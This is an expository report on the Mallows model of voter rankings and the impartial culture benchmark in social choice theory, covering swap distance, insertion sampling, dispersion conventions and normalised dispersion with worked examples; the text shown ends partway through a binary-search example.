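# The Mallows model of voter rankings and the impartial culture benchmark

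## Why generate voters at random, and what is impartial culture?

The Mallows model and impartial culture are two ways to generate artificial voters. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision, use both to find out how a voting rule behaves over many elections. Under impartial culture, each voter ranks the candidates at random, with every ranking equally likely. Under the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957, voters' rankings cluster around one shared ranking, and a ranking is less likely the further it is from the shared one. Impartial culture is the simpler model and the usual benchmark for the others.

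### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

A ranking is one voter's order of all the candidates from best to worst, with no ties. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). There are six for three candidates, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten. A profile is the list of rankings of all n voters in one election. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie.

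Take nine voters and three candidates, a, b and c:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a > b > c |
| 3 | c > b > a |
| 2 | b > c > a |

These ballots elect a different candidate under each of three rules. Plurality counts only first places, so a wins with four, against three for c and two for b. Instant-runoff voting removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot, and repeats until someone holds a majority. Here b is removed first, both of b's voters move to c, and c beats a by five to four. The Borda rule uses the whole ranking, giving two points for first place, one for second and none for last (with m candidates, the scale runs from m − 1 down to 0), and b wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others.

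In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time instead. Five of the nine voters prefer b to a, and six prefer b to c, so b beats each rival head to head. A candidate who beats every rival this way is the Condorcet winner, and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is a Condorcet extension. Plurality and instant-runoff voting did not elect b, so neither is a Condorcet extension.

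Copeland and MaxiMin, which Shah and Micha define in their lecture slides on voting, are two common rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Copeland gives a candidate one point for every rival beaten, so b scores 2, c scores 1 and a scores 0. MaxiMin scores candidates by the number of supporters they have in their worst head-to-head contest, which gives 5 for b, 4 for a and 3 for c. A Condorcet winner has the highest Copeland score because no other candidate beats all m − 1 rivals. It also has the highest MaxiMin score because more than half of the voters support it in every contest, while every other candidate loses at least one. Borda also elects b here, but it does not always elect the Condorcet winner. If three voters hold a > b > c and two hold b > c > a, a majority ranks a first, but a loses to b by six points to seven.

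There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose that one of the three voters with c > b > a switches to c > a > b. Now five voters prefer a to b, six prefer b to c, and five prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle, the core of the Condorcet paradox. Each voter's ranking is consistent, so no voter belongs to all three majorities.

| Rule | Winner in the first profile | Winner after the one change |
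|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | a |
| Instant-runoff | c | c |
| Borda | b | b |
| Copeland | b | a, b and c tie |
| MaxiMin | b | a and b tie |

### From "can fail" to "how often"

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from around 1950, shows that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. Any rule that turns a profile into a collective ranking of three or more candidates must sometimes override a unanimous preference, or let the ranking of two candidates depend on what voters think of a third, or else leave the whole decision to one voter. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) describes the vast literature on how probable the resulting paradoxes are.

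Arrow's theorem alone gives only a weak bound on how often a voting rule produces a cyclic result. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) illustrates this with n voters who each pick one of the six rankings of three candidates at random, so that all 6ⁿ profiles are equally likely. If a rule respects unanimity, judges each pair of candidates separately and has no dictator, Arrow's theorem guarantees a cyclic result on at least one profile, and hence with probability at least 6⁻ⁿ. For ten voters this bound is about one in 60 million, which is too small to be a reason to reject a voting rule. The paper also announces a stronger theorem, that a rule which judges pairs separately and avoids cycles with probability close enough to 1 must nearly coincide with one of the few rules that never produce a cycle. The threshold does not depend on the number of voters. This stronger theorem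 still depends on an assumption about how voters arrive at their rankings.

In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) looked for the most extreme form of each of five paradoxes, then used randomly generated profiles to judge whether they had any practical importance. In one of the five, a Condorcet winner scores lower than some other candidate under every points system that gives more points for a higher place. An electorate choosing a rule would want to know how likely such a profile is, not only that it can exist. More recently, *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) examines how often instant-runoff voting produces that outcome, using several models of voter behaviour and a large collection of real elections.

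To measure how often a voting rule fails, we need to know how likely each profile is. A culture is a probability distribution over profiles. In the simplest kind, each voter draws a ranking independently from the same distribution, so the probability of each ranking is all we need to specify. A rule's failure rate is the total probability of the profiles on which it fails. When there are too many profiles to check, a computer can estimate this rate by drawing many profiles from the culture and calculating the share on which the rule fails. The same profile can have different probabilities under different cultures, so a failure rate means very little unless the culture is stated.

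Researchers generate voters at random partly because real elections seldom record the complete rankings that the theory needs. A plurality ballot records only a first choice. Where voters do rank candidates, many jurisdictions limit how many they can rank, as *An autocomplete model for elections* (2026) points out. The same paper finds that most studies still rely on a short list of generators, including impartial culture, the Mallows model and the resampling of ballots from an observed election. Artificial voters also let a researcher change the number of candidates or voters while holding everything else fixed.

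### Impartial culture

Impartial culture (IC) is the culture in which each voter independently draws one of the m! rankings with equal probability. With three candidates, each of the six rankings (a > b > c, a > c > b, b > a > c, b > c > a, c > a > b and c > b > a) has probability 1/6. Every profile of n voters then has the same probability, (1/m!)ⁿ, so a failure rate is the share of profiles in which the failure occurs.

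*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) traces the first use of impartial culture to *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952), by the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud. Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* recounts that the article appeared in the same journal issue as the French text of a lecture Arrow had given in Paris that June. Guilbaud wanted to know whether majority cycles were exceptional. He thought the records of real assemblies could supply isolated examples but no valid frequency, so he counted possible cases instead.

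With three voters there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle arises only if the voters hold a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, one each, or the reverses of those three rankings. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, which gives 12 cyclic profiles out of 216, or 5.6 percent. This share rises slowly with the number of voters, towards a limit of about 8.8 percent.

Guilbaud meant these figures as a baseline rather than a forecast. He argued that if cycles turned up much more often than one time in ten over a long run of real votes, it would make sense to look for a specific cause that set opinions against each other. In modern terms, he was using impartial culture as a null hypothesis, and that is still the best argument for the model. Boehmer and colleagues report wide agreement that it does not generate realistic elections. But it has no parameters, so every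 experiment that uses it uses the same distribution, and results from different papers have a common point of comparison. Boehmer and colleagues accept it for that purpose and strongly encourage researchers to run other models alongside it.

Impartial culture (IC) is also unrealistic because every head-to-head contest is a tie in the population from which voters are drawn. For any two candidates, exactly half of the possible rankings put the first above the second, since reversing a ranking reverses every preference in it. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, call any culture with this property a culture of indifference. The indifference describes only the population as a whole, as each voter has a strict ranking. The winner of a simulated election under IC is therefore decided by chance. Adding voters makes the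 contests closer as a share of the vote. With 10,000 voters, the share that prefers a to b has a standard deviation of half a percentage point around 50 percent, so practically every large election under IC is close between all the candidates at once.

Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) makes every possible set of vote totals for the rankings equally likely. Boehmer and colleagues credit it to Kuga and Nagatani (1974) and to Fishburn and Gehrlein (1978). With two voters and two candidates, a and b, either both voters prefer a, both prefer b, or one prefers each. These three outcomes are equally likely under IAC, so the voters disagree with probability 1/3, compared with 1/2 under IC.

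### Swap distance and voters who agree

How closely two rankings resemble each other matters when voters lean towards a common order, but not under IC. One measure of resemblance is the swap distance, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance. It is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings order differently.

The rankings a > b > c > d and b > d > a > c agree on three of the six pairs of candidates (a and c, b and c, b and d) and disagree on the other three (a and b, a and d, c and d), so their swap distance is 3. The swap distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Here, a > b > c > d becomes b > a > c > d, then b > a > d > c, then b > d > a > c. Identical rankings are at distance 0, and a ranking and its reverse are at the maximum distance, m(m − 1)/2, which is 6 for four candidates. A ranking drawn under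 IC disagrees with any fixed ranking on half of the pairs on average, so its expected distance from that ranking is m(m − 1)/4.

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the votes. For the nine voters in the first profile, that ranking is b > c > a, with a total distance of 11, although only two of them cast it. Kemeny is also a Condorcet extension, so it ranks the Condorcet winner, b, first.

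Suppose three voters each choose a > b > c with probability 1/2 and each of the other five rankings with probability 1/10. Guilbaud's twelve profiles are still the only ones with a cycle, but their total probability drops from 5.6 to 3.6 percent. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) describes a model, introduced by Williamson and Sargent in 1967, that starts from impartial culture and gives one ranking some extra probability. However small the extra amount, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of voters grows, whereas under IC it approaches a positive value.

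Under impartial culture (IC), a voting rule has to pick a winner from an electorate with no common opinion. The Mallows model instead makes voters tend to agree, because rankings a few swaps away from a shared order are more likely than under IC and distant ones are less likely. We can use it to study how the same rule behaves when voters tend to agree, and how much agreement it takes before plurality, instant-runoff and Borda stop electing three different candidates.

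## How does the Mallows model cluster rankings around a reference order?

To draw votes from the Mallows model, we choose a reference order r, the ranking around which votes will cluster, and a dispersion φ (the Greek letter phi) between 0 and 1. Each voter then submits the ranking v with probability

P(v) = φᵈ / Z

Here d is the swap distance between v and r, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all m! rankings add up to 1:

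Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹)

Each additional pair of candidates that a ranking orders differently from the reference order r multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. With three candidates, the reference order a > b > c and φ = 0.5, each disagreement halves the probability. The normalizing constant Z is then 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625.

| Ranking | Swap distance from a > b > c | φᵈ | Probability |
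|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| a > c > b | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| b > a > c | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| b > c > a | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| c > a > b | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| c > b > a | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 |

The reference order has a probability of 38 percent and its reverse just under 5 percent. Under impartial culture (IC), each would have a probability of 16.7 percent.

At φ = 1, disagreements with the reference order do not make a ranking less likely. Every φᵈ equals 1, Z equals m!, and the model is IC. At φ = 0, every voter submits the reference order. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, illustrate this range with athletes who compete in a series of contests. A φ near 0 means the athletes differ greatly in strength, so a weaker athlete seldom finishes ahead of a stronger one. With φ near 1, even the weakest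 may occasionally win.

For any φ below 1, the reference order is the most likely ranking, but it can still be rare. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, Z is about 296, so about one voter in 296 submits exactly the reference order. That is still some 12,000 times as often as under IC.

The Mallows model is attractive because we only have to specify one ranking and one number. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, calls a model "saturated" if every ranking has its own freely chosen probability. With ten candidates, such a model requires more than 3.6 million numbers.

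### Where the formula comes from

In his 1957 paper *Non-Null Ranking Models*, Mallows derived the formula by modelling a judge who compares the candidates two at a time. The null model in the title is impartial culture.

The idea of such a judge was older. Marden describes a general version named after Babington Smith, who reportedly proposed it in 1950. The judge compares every pair of candidates independently, and each pair has its own probability of going one way. The judge repeats the whole set of comparisons until the answers contain no cycle, then reports the ranking they form. For ten candidates, this model needs 45 probabilities, one per pair.

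Mallows reduced the probabilities of comparing each pair of candidates correctly to two parameters. He assumed that the candidates have a known order of popularity and made these probabilities depend on it. One parameter, θ, controls how much rarer mistakes become as the candidates get further apart in this reference order. If θ has no effect, the judge compares every pair correctly with the same probability p, however far apart the candidates are. Researchers now call this special case the Mallows model.

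Suppose that the reference order is a > b > c and that the judge gets each comparison right with probability 2/3. Three comparisons can turn out in eight ways:

| Pairs the judge gets wrong | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | a > b > c | 8/27 |
| b and c | a > c > b | 4/27 |
| a and b | b > a > c | 4/27 |
| a and c | cycle | 4/27 |
| a and b, a and c | b > c > a | 2/27 |
| a and c, b and c | c > a > b | 2/27 |
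| a and b, b and c | cycle | 2/27 |
| all three | c > b > a | 1/27 |

The two cycles have a combined probability of 6/27. Once the judge discards them, the six remaining rankings have a combined probability of 21/27. Dividing each ranking's probability by 21/27 gives 8/21, 4/21, 4/21, 2/21, 2/21 and 1/21, which are the Mallows probabilities for φ = 0.5.

The same thing happens with any number of candidates. With m candidates, there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A ranking at distance d from the reference order requires d wrong answers and M − d right ones, which has probability pᴹ⁻ᵈ(1 − p)ᵈ = pᴹ × ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ. The factor pᴹ is the same for every ranking, so it drops out when we rescale the surviving probabilities to add up to 1. Each ranking's probability is therefore proportional to φᵈ, where φ = (1 − p)/p.

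This process is impractical for generating votes on a computer when there are more than a few candidates. Liu and Moitra (2018) call it inefficient in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*. The share of attempts that produce a ranking is Z divided by (1 + φ)ᴹ. With φ = 0.5, that share is 78 percent for three candidates and about one in 284,000 for ten.

Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, trace the model back to Condorcet, who saw voters as fallible judges of which policies would benefit society most. On this reading, the reference order is the true ranking and every departure from it is a mistake. Lu and Boutilier accept this reading for some uses, such as ranking web pages by how well they explain the symptoms of norovirus, but think it entirely inappropriate for a group choosing a restaurant, whose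 members have different tastes. Their own work uses the model to describe a population with varied preferences. The probabilities are the same on both readings. In a simulated election, it is usually safer to treat the reference order as the electorate's common leaning, since the formula doesn't require that leaning to be correct.

### Three ways to write the dispersion

Papers report the same quantity in at least three forms:

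- as the base φ, so that a ranking has probability proportional to φᵈ;
- as a rate ρ (rho), so that the probability is proportional to exp(−ρd), which gives φ = exp(−ρ) and ρ = −ln φ;
- as the judge's chance p of a correct comparison, which gives φ = (1 − p)/p and p = 1/(1 + φ).

| φ | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.833 |
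| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.909 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.000 |

Papers use different notation for the same model. Lu and Boutilier write λ for the rate, Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues (2014) write β in *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models*, and *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) uses θ. Marden puts γ in the exponent without a minus sign, so a negative γ produces clustering. Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, uses p for the chance of a correct comparison, as above, but Lu and Boutilier use p for the chance of an error, so their conversion is φ = p/(1 − p).

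The symbol φ is easy to misread because papers use it for different parameters. This report uses it for the base, but *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) and *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) both use it for the rate. A rate of 0.5 corresponds to a base of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and a φ of 0 means impartial culture in those papers but unanimity here. The original 1957 formula uses yet another convention. As Marden gives it, the chance of a correct comparison works out as φ²/(1 + φ²), so the 1957 parameter has to be √2 to match a φ of 0.5 here. Anyone who borrows a dispersion value from a paper should first check which value gives impartial culture there.

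### Building a ranking by insertion

The judge wastes effort because a cycle shows up only after several comparisons. *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* (Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter, 2004) introduces a way to build random rankings that can't produce a cycle, and the Mallows model is a special case of it. The paper needed this method for a proof relating two models of approval voting, in which voters approve a set of candidates instead of ranking them.

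The method takes the candidates in reference order and inserts them one by one into a growing list. Each newcomer starts at the bottom and may move up past some of the candidates already there. Moving past one more candidate multiplies the probability by φ. In the example:

1. Put a on the list.
2. Insert b. It stays below a with weight 1 or moves above a with weight 1/2. The weights add up to 3/2, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.
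3. Insert c. It stays at the bottom with weight 1, moves past one candidate with weight 1/2, or moves past both with weight 1/4. The weights add up to 7/4, so the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

| List after step 2 | c stays last (4/7) | c passes one (2/7) | c passes both (1/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b (2/3) | a > b > c: 8/21 | a > c > b: 4/21 | c > a > b: 2/21 |
| b > a (1/3) | b > a > c: 4/21 | b > c > a: 2/21 | c > b > a: 1/21 |

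The i-th candidate of the reference order enters at position j, counted from the top, with probability φⁱ⁻ʲ / (1 + φ + … + φⁱ⁻¹). This probability doesn't depend on how the earlier candidates are arranged.

Lu and Boutilier's proof that this gives exactly the Mallows probabilities also explains the formula for Z. When the i-th candidate enters at position j, it moves past i − j candidates that stand above it in the reference order, which creates i − j disagreements. Later insertions never change the relative order of candidates already on the list, so the swap distance is the sum of these disagreements. In one of Lu and Boutilier's examples, the reference order is a > b > c > d and the insertions are at positions 1, 1, 2 and 3. The list grows from a to b > a, then b > c > a, then b > c > d > a. Candidates b, c and d each move past one other candidate, so the swap distance is 3.

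The probability of a whole ranking is the product of its insertion probabilities. The numerators multiply to φᵈ. The denominators are 1, 1 + φ, 1 + φ + φ² and so on for every ranking, and their product is the Z stated earlier. Each ranking comes from exactly one sequence of insertions, so the probabilities φᵈ/Z add up to 1.

Insertion is fast. Lu and Boutilier calculate that the time to draw one ranking grows at worst with the square of the number of candidates, and roughly in proportion to that number if φ isn't too close to 1, because most newly inserted candidates stay near the bottom. At φ = 0.5, a new candidate moves past fewer than one other on average. Insertion is now the standard sampling method. The Python package prefsampling uses it to generate artificial votes, and *MenuNet* (2026) uses it to simulate preferences for testing a matching-market mechanism. A public dataset, *Profiles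 of rankings by the Mallows model* (2025), holds 1,000 profiles for each combination of number of candidates (3 to 30), number of voters (10 to 1,000) and dispersion (thirteen values between 0.1 and 1). It holds as many again with normalised dispersion, a rescaled parameter that takes the number of candidates into account. The files don't fix a reference order, so users can choose their own. This works because changing the reference order r only relabels the candidates and leaves Z unchanged.

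We can also build the ranking from the top. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) describes the Mallows model as repeated selection, in which the voter picks a favourite, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. Marden works through an example with the reference order a > b > c > d > e and the final ranking b > d > e > c > a. The voter first moves b up one place, past a. Then d moves up two places, past a and c, and e does the same. Finally, c moves up one place, past a. The total, six places, is the swap distance between the two rankings. The number of places moved at each pick is independent of the other picks, and each place again multiplies the probability by φ.

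### First places and head-to-head contests

Selection from the top gives the chance of a first place almost at once. For the i-th candidate of the reference order to come first, it has to move past the i − 1 candidates above it, which costs φⁱ⁻¹. The remaining candidates then form a Mallows ranking of their own, with the same total weight whoever has left. The i-th candidate is therefore first with probability

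φⁱ⁻¹ / (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹)

In the example this gives 4/7 for a, 2/7 for b and 1/7 for c. In the table of six rankings, the two that start with a have probabilities 8/21 and 4/21, which also add up to 4/7. Each candidate's expected plurality score is φ times that of the candidate just above it in the reference order. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, the first can expect half of all first places and the last about 0.1 percent. At φ = 0.9 the figures are 15 and 6 percent, fairly close to the 10 percent that every candidate can expect under IC.

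Awasthi and colleagues build their method for estimating the model on these first-place probabilities because, they point out, the probability that the i-th candidate lands in position j has no closed expression in general. Boehmer and colleagues note an exception for the top candidate of the reference order, which lands in position j with probability φʲ⁻¹ / (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹). This is also the probability that the j-th candidate lands first. In the example, a is first, second or third with probability 4/7, 2/7 or 1/7.

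If a is immediately above b in the reference order, a ranking drawn from the model places a above b with probability 1/(1 + φ), which *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also proves. Swapping a and b in any ranking, while leaving everyone else in place, changes its distance from the reference order by exactly 1. The total number of disagreements involving third candidates stays the same, because each third candidate is either above both a and b or below both in the reference order. Only the order of a and b relative to each other affects the distance. The rankings can therefore be paired by this swap, and in each pair the ranking with a above b is 1/φ times as likely as the other. For φ = 0.5, the probability that a is above b is 2/3. In the table, the rankings with a above b have probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which sum to 14/21, or 2/3.

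Candidates further apart in the reference order keep their order more often. Three rankings place a above c, with probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 4/21, which add up to 16/21, or 76 percent. This is higher than the two-in-three chance that the judge in Mallows's story compares a and c correctly, and Marden warns against confusing the two numbers. They differ because a judge who gets only a and c wrong has produced a cycle and must start again. The judge can therefore report a ranking with c above a only after getting another pair wrong too, so this error is less common in the reported rankings than in the individual comparisons.

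Insertion gives the general formula. Let the two candidates be k places apart in the reference order. Candidates outside the stretch between them don't matter. Those further down arrive later and leave the pair's order alone, and we could just as well build the ranking from the bottom, in which case those further up arrive later. Within the stretch, the upper candidate has s others above it just before the last insertion, with probability proportional to φˢ. The lower candidate then arrives and moves past t others, with probability proportional to φᵗ. It stays below the upper candidate as long as s + t is at most k − 1. A given total z − 1 can arise in z ways, so the upper candidate stays ahead with probability

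(1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + kφᵏ⁻¹) / [(1 + φ + … + φᵏ⁻¹) × (1 + φ + … + φᵏ)]

*Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) states the formula in this form and credits it to Mallows. For k = 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + φ). For k = 2 and φ = 0.5, it gives 2/(1.5 × 1.75), which is 16/21 again.

| Places apart in the reference order | Upper candidate ahead, φ = 0.5 | Upper candidate ahead, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 52.6% |
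| 2 | 76.2% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| 9 | 99.2% | 66.1% |

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* proves that two candidates are always more likely to keep their reference order the further apart they are in it. This probability doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so two neighbours are as likely to keep their order among three candidates as among thirty.

For any φ below 1, a voter ranks the candidate who is higher in the reference order ahead of the other with probability above one half. A Mallows population therefore has a majority preference on every pair of candidates, whereas under IC every pair is tied in the population. These majority preferences match the reference order, so they contain no cycle. A cycle can still occur in a sample of voters, but only by chance.

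### What the formula rules out

All of this follows from a single formula, and so do some strong restrictions on what an electorate can look like.

The most important assumption is that opinion has one peak. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander's *Learning Rich Rankings* groups the Mallows model with other simple models that centre on a single order. An electorate with two opposed camps doesn't fit. A ranking and its reverse disagree on every pair of candidates, so their distances from the reference order always add up to M, the number of pairs. The product of their probabilities is therefore φᴹ/Z² for every ranking and its reverse. This product is largest at φ = 1, where both probabilities are 1/m!. (The average distance over all rankings is M/2, and the average of φᵈ is at least φ raised to the average distance.) So a ranking and its reverse can't both be more common than under IC. In the nine-voter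 profile from the previous section, four voters (44 percent) held a > b > c and three (33 percent) held the exact reverse. No Mallows culture for three candidates gives both of these rankings more than 16.7 percent. Nine voters could still produce such a profile by luck, but a large Mallows electorate practically never would. Liu and Moitra recommend a mixture of several Mallows models for populations made up of distinct groups.

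The Mallows model also assumes that all voters share the same dispersion φ. Suppose that 40 percent of an electorate always submit a > b > c and the other 60 percent vote as under IC. Then a > b > c has probability 1/2 and each of the other five rankings has probability 1/10, as in the electorate used earlier to show how agreement makes cycles rarer. Both groups are Mallows voters with the same reference order, the first at φ = 0 and the second at φ = 1. No single φ describes the whole electorate, because any φ below 1 would make the reverse order, c > b > a, less likely than a > c > b, and here the two are equally likely. A mix of well-informed and indifferent voters therefore differs from a Mallows electorate with an intermediate φ.

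The dispersion is also the same at every position in the reference order. With φ = 0.5, a voter reverses the ninth and tenth candidates in that order one time in three, as often as the first and second. Voters who have thought hard about their favourite and barely about the rest would presumably be more erratic further down. Marden describes versions of the model with a separate parameter for each stage or candidate, as do Lu and Boutilier.

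Each swap away from the reference order lowers a ranking's probability by the same factor. In the example, a > c > b and b > a > c are equally likely, although only b > a > c changes the voter's first choice. The factor is also the same whether the two swapped candidates are close allies or bitter opponents. This follows from measuring resemblance by swap distance. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) writes the model with an arbitrary distance in the exponent and mentions two common alternatives to swap distance. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each candidate has moved, and Spearman's rho, used as a distance, adds up the squares of those numbers.

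| Ranking | Swap distance from a > b > c | Footrule | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a > c > b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b > a > c | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b > c > a | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c > a > b | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c > b > a | 3 | 4 | 8 |

If the reference order is a > b > c, the footrule makes the complete reversal, c > b > a, as likely as b > c > a and c > a > b. Under all three distances, a > c > b and b > a > c have the same probability, so swapping the top two alternatives makes a ranking no less likely than swapping the bottom two.

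Researchers mostly choose the swap distance because it is easy to work with. The product formula for Z and the independent insertions both depend on it. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* cites the statistician Persi Diaconis, who recommended the swap distance in 1988 for its interpretability and tractability, among other virtues, but the paper adds that another distance may suit a given set of data better. Ease of use is not evidence that the swap distance reflects how people vote, so a result that depends on how much particular swaps count would be worth checking under another distance.

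### Are the votes independent?

Researchers describe Mallows votes both as independent and as correlated, because the votes are independent if we hold the reference order fixed but correlated if we treat it as random.

Given the reference order, each voter draws a ranking independently from the same distribution, so the probability of a profile is the product of the individual probabilities. For n voters, this product is φᴰ/Zⁿ, where D is the total swap distance between the votes and the reference order, the same kind of total that the Kemeny rule minimises. Two profiles with the same D are therefore equally likely, and Marden points out that the votes contain no information about the dispersion beyond D.

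Six of Guilbaud's twelve cyclic profiles for three voters contain the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, so D = 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The other six contain the reverse rankings, so D = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. With φ = 0.5, their total probability from the product is 6 × (1/16 + 1/32) / Z³, or 3.1 percent, compared with 5.6 percent under IC.

A simulation can also draw the reference order at random for each election, with all m! orders equally likely, an option the prefsampling package offers. If we don't know which order was drawn, a single vote is equally likely to be any ranking. In the example, averaging over all six possible reference orders gives each ranking probability (8 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1)/21 × 1/6 = 1/6. One ballot from each of a million such elections would therefore be indistinguishable from a million ballots drawn under IC.

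Two ballots from the same election do show it. Both voters submit the same ranking with probability (8² + 4² + 4² + 2² + 2² + 1²)/21², which is 105/441, or 5/21. Under IC the probability is 1/6. If the first ballot reads a > b > c, the second has these chances:

| Second voter's ranking | Probability, φ = 0.5 | Probability, IC |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 23.8% | 16.7% |
| a > c > b or b > a > c | 19.0% each | 16.7% each |
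| b > c > a or c > a > b | 13.6% each | 16.7% each |
| c > b > a | 10.9% | 16.7% |

Seeing the first ballot makes some reference orders more plausible, which helps predict the second, even though neither voter influenced the other. The votes cluster only because they share a reference order, so a simulation must draw that order once per election. If it drew a new one for every voter, the votes would follow IC at any dispersion.

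A voting rule's failure rate is the same whether the reference order is fixed or random, as long as the rule treats all candidates alike, because renaming the candidates only renames the winner. Tie-breaking can violate this condition. If a program always uses the reference order a > b > c and breaks ties alphabetically, every tie involving a goes to the candidate voters were already most likely to favour, and the rule will look better at electing that candidate than it is.

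## What does a given dispersion mean when the number of candidates changes?

An electorate with φ = 0.5 is in loose agreement when there are three candidates but close to unanimous when there are a hundred. Each disagreement with the reference order multiplies a ranking's probability by φ in both elections, but the number of pairs a voter could disagree on rises from 3 to 4,950. To compare elections of different sizes, we need to know the typical distance between a vote and the reference order, and the maximum possible distance.

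### The expected swap distance

When we build a ranking by insertion, its swap distance from the reference order is the total number of candidates that the newcomers move past. For φ below 1, the average number that the i-th candidate passes is

φ/(1 − φ) − iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ)

The expected swap distance is the sum of these averages:

E = mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ), with i running from 1 to m

With the reference order a > b > c and φ = 0.5, b passes 1/3 of a candidate on average and c passes 4/7, for a total of 19/21, or about 0.90 swaps. At φ = 1, the i-th candidate passes half of the i − 1 candidates above it on average, so the total for m candidates is m(m − 1)/4, the same as under impartial culture (IC).

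Diaconis and Ram, in *Analysis of systematic scan Metropolis algorithms using Iwahori-Hecke algebra techniques* (2000), derive this formula and one for the variance. They also note that the swap distance is approximately normal when there are many candidates, because it is a sum of independent parts. With 100 candidates and φ = 0.5, the mean is 97 and the standard deviation is 14, so about 95 percent of voters are between 70 and 125 swaps from the reference order. Under IC, the mean is 2,475.

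The gap is so large because a new candidate passes fewer than φ/(1 − φ) others on average, however long the list is. That limit is one candidate at φ = 0.5, four at φ = 0.8 and nine at φ = 0.9. Under IC, the hundredth candidate passes an average of 49.5. For any fixed φ below 1, the expected distance therefore grows at most in proportion to m, while under IC it grows with the square of m, so their ratio falls to zero. *Classical patterns in Mallows permutations* (2024) gives mφ/(1 − φ) as the leading approximation for long rankings.

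| Candidates | Expected distance under IC | Expected distance, φ = 0.5 | Share of IC value | Expected distance, φ = 0.8 | Share of IC value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 7.3 | 0.32 | 15.9 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 95 | 17.3 | 0.18 | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 612.5 | 47.3 | 0.08 | 169 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2,475 | 97.3 | 0.04 | 369 | 0.15 |

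With 100 candidates and φ = 0.5, a voter disagrees with the reference order on 2 percent of all pairs. Hardly anyone submits exactly the reference order, but voters mostly swap candidates who are close together in it, so their overall rankings are nearly identical.

### Normalised dispersion

The "share of IC value" in the table is the normalised dispersion, or norm-φ:

norm-φ = E / (m(m − 1)/4)

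Norm-φ is 0 when all voters hold the reference order and 1 under IC. At norm-φ = 0.5, voters disagree with the reference order on a quarter of all pairs on average, half as often as IC voters do. For a fixed number of candidates, φ and norm-φ describe the same set of cultures, so the choice between them matters only when the number of candidates changes.

The idea comes from Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, in *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021). Their original parameter, rel-φ, divides by the total number of pairs, so it equals 0.5 under IC and is always half of norm-φ. For instance, the rel-φ of 0.375 that they fitted to political elections becomes a norm-φ of 0.75 in *Map of Elections* (2024).

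Sampling still requires the ordinary φ, and nobody has a closed formula for getting from norm-φ back to it. But E rises steadily with φ, as Boehmer and colleagues prove in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, so a binary search finds the right value. Suppose we want norm-φ = 0.5 with ten candidates:

1. Try φ = 0.5. The formula gives a norm-φ of 0.32, which is too low.
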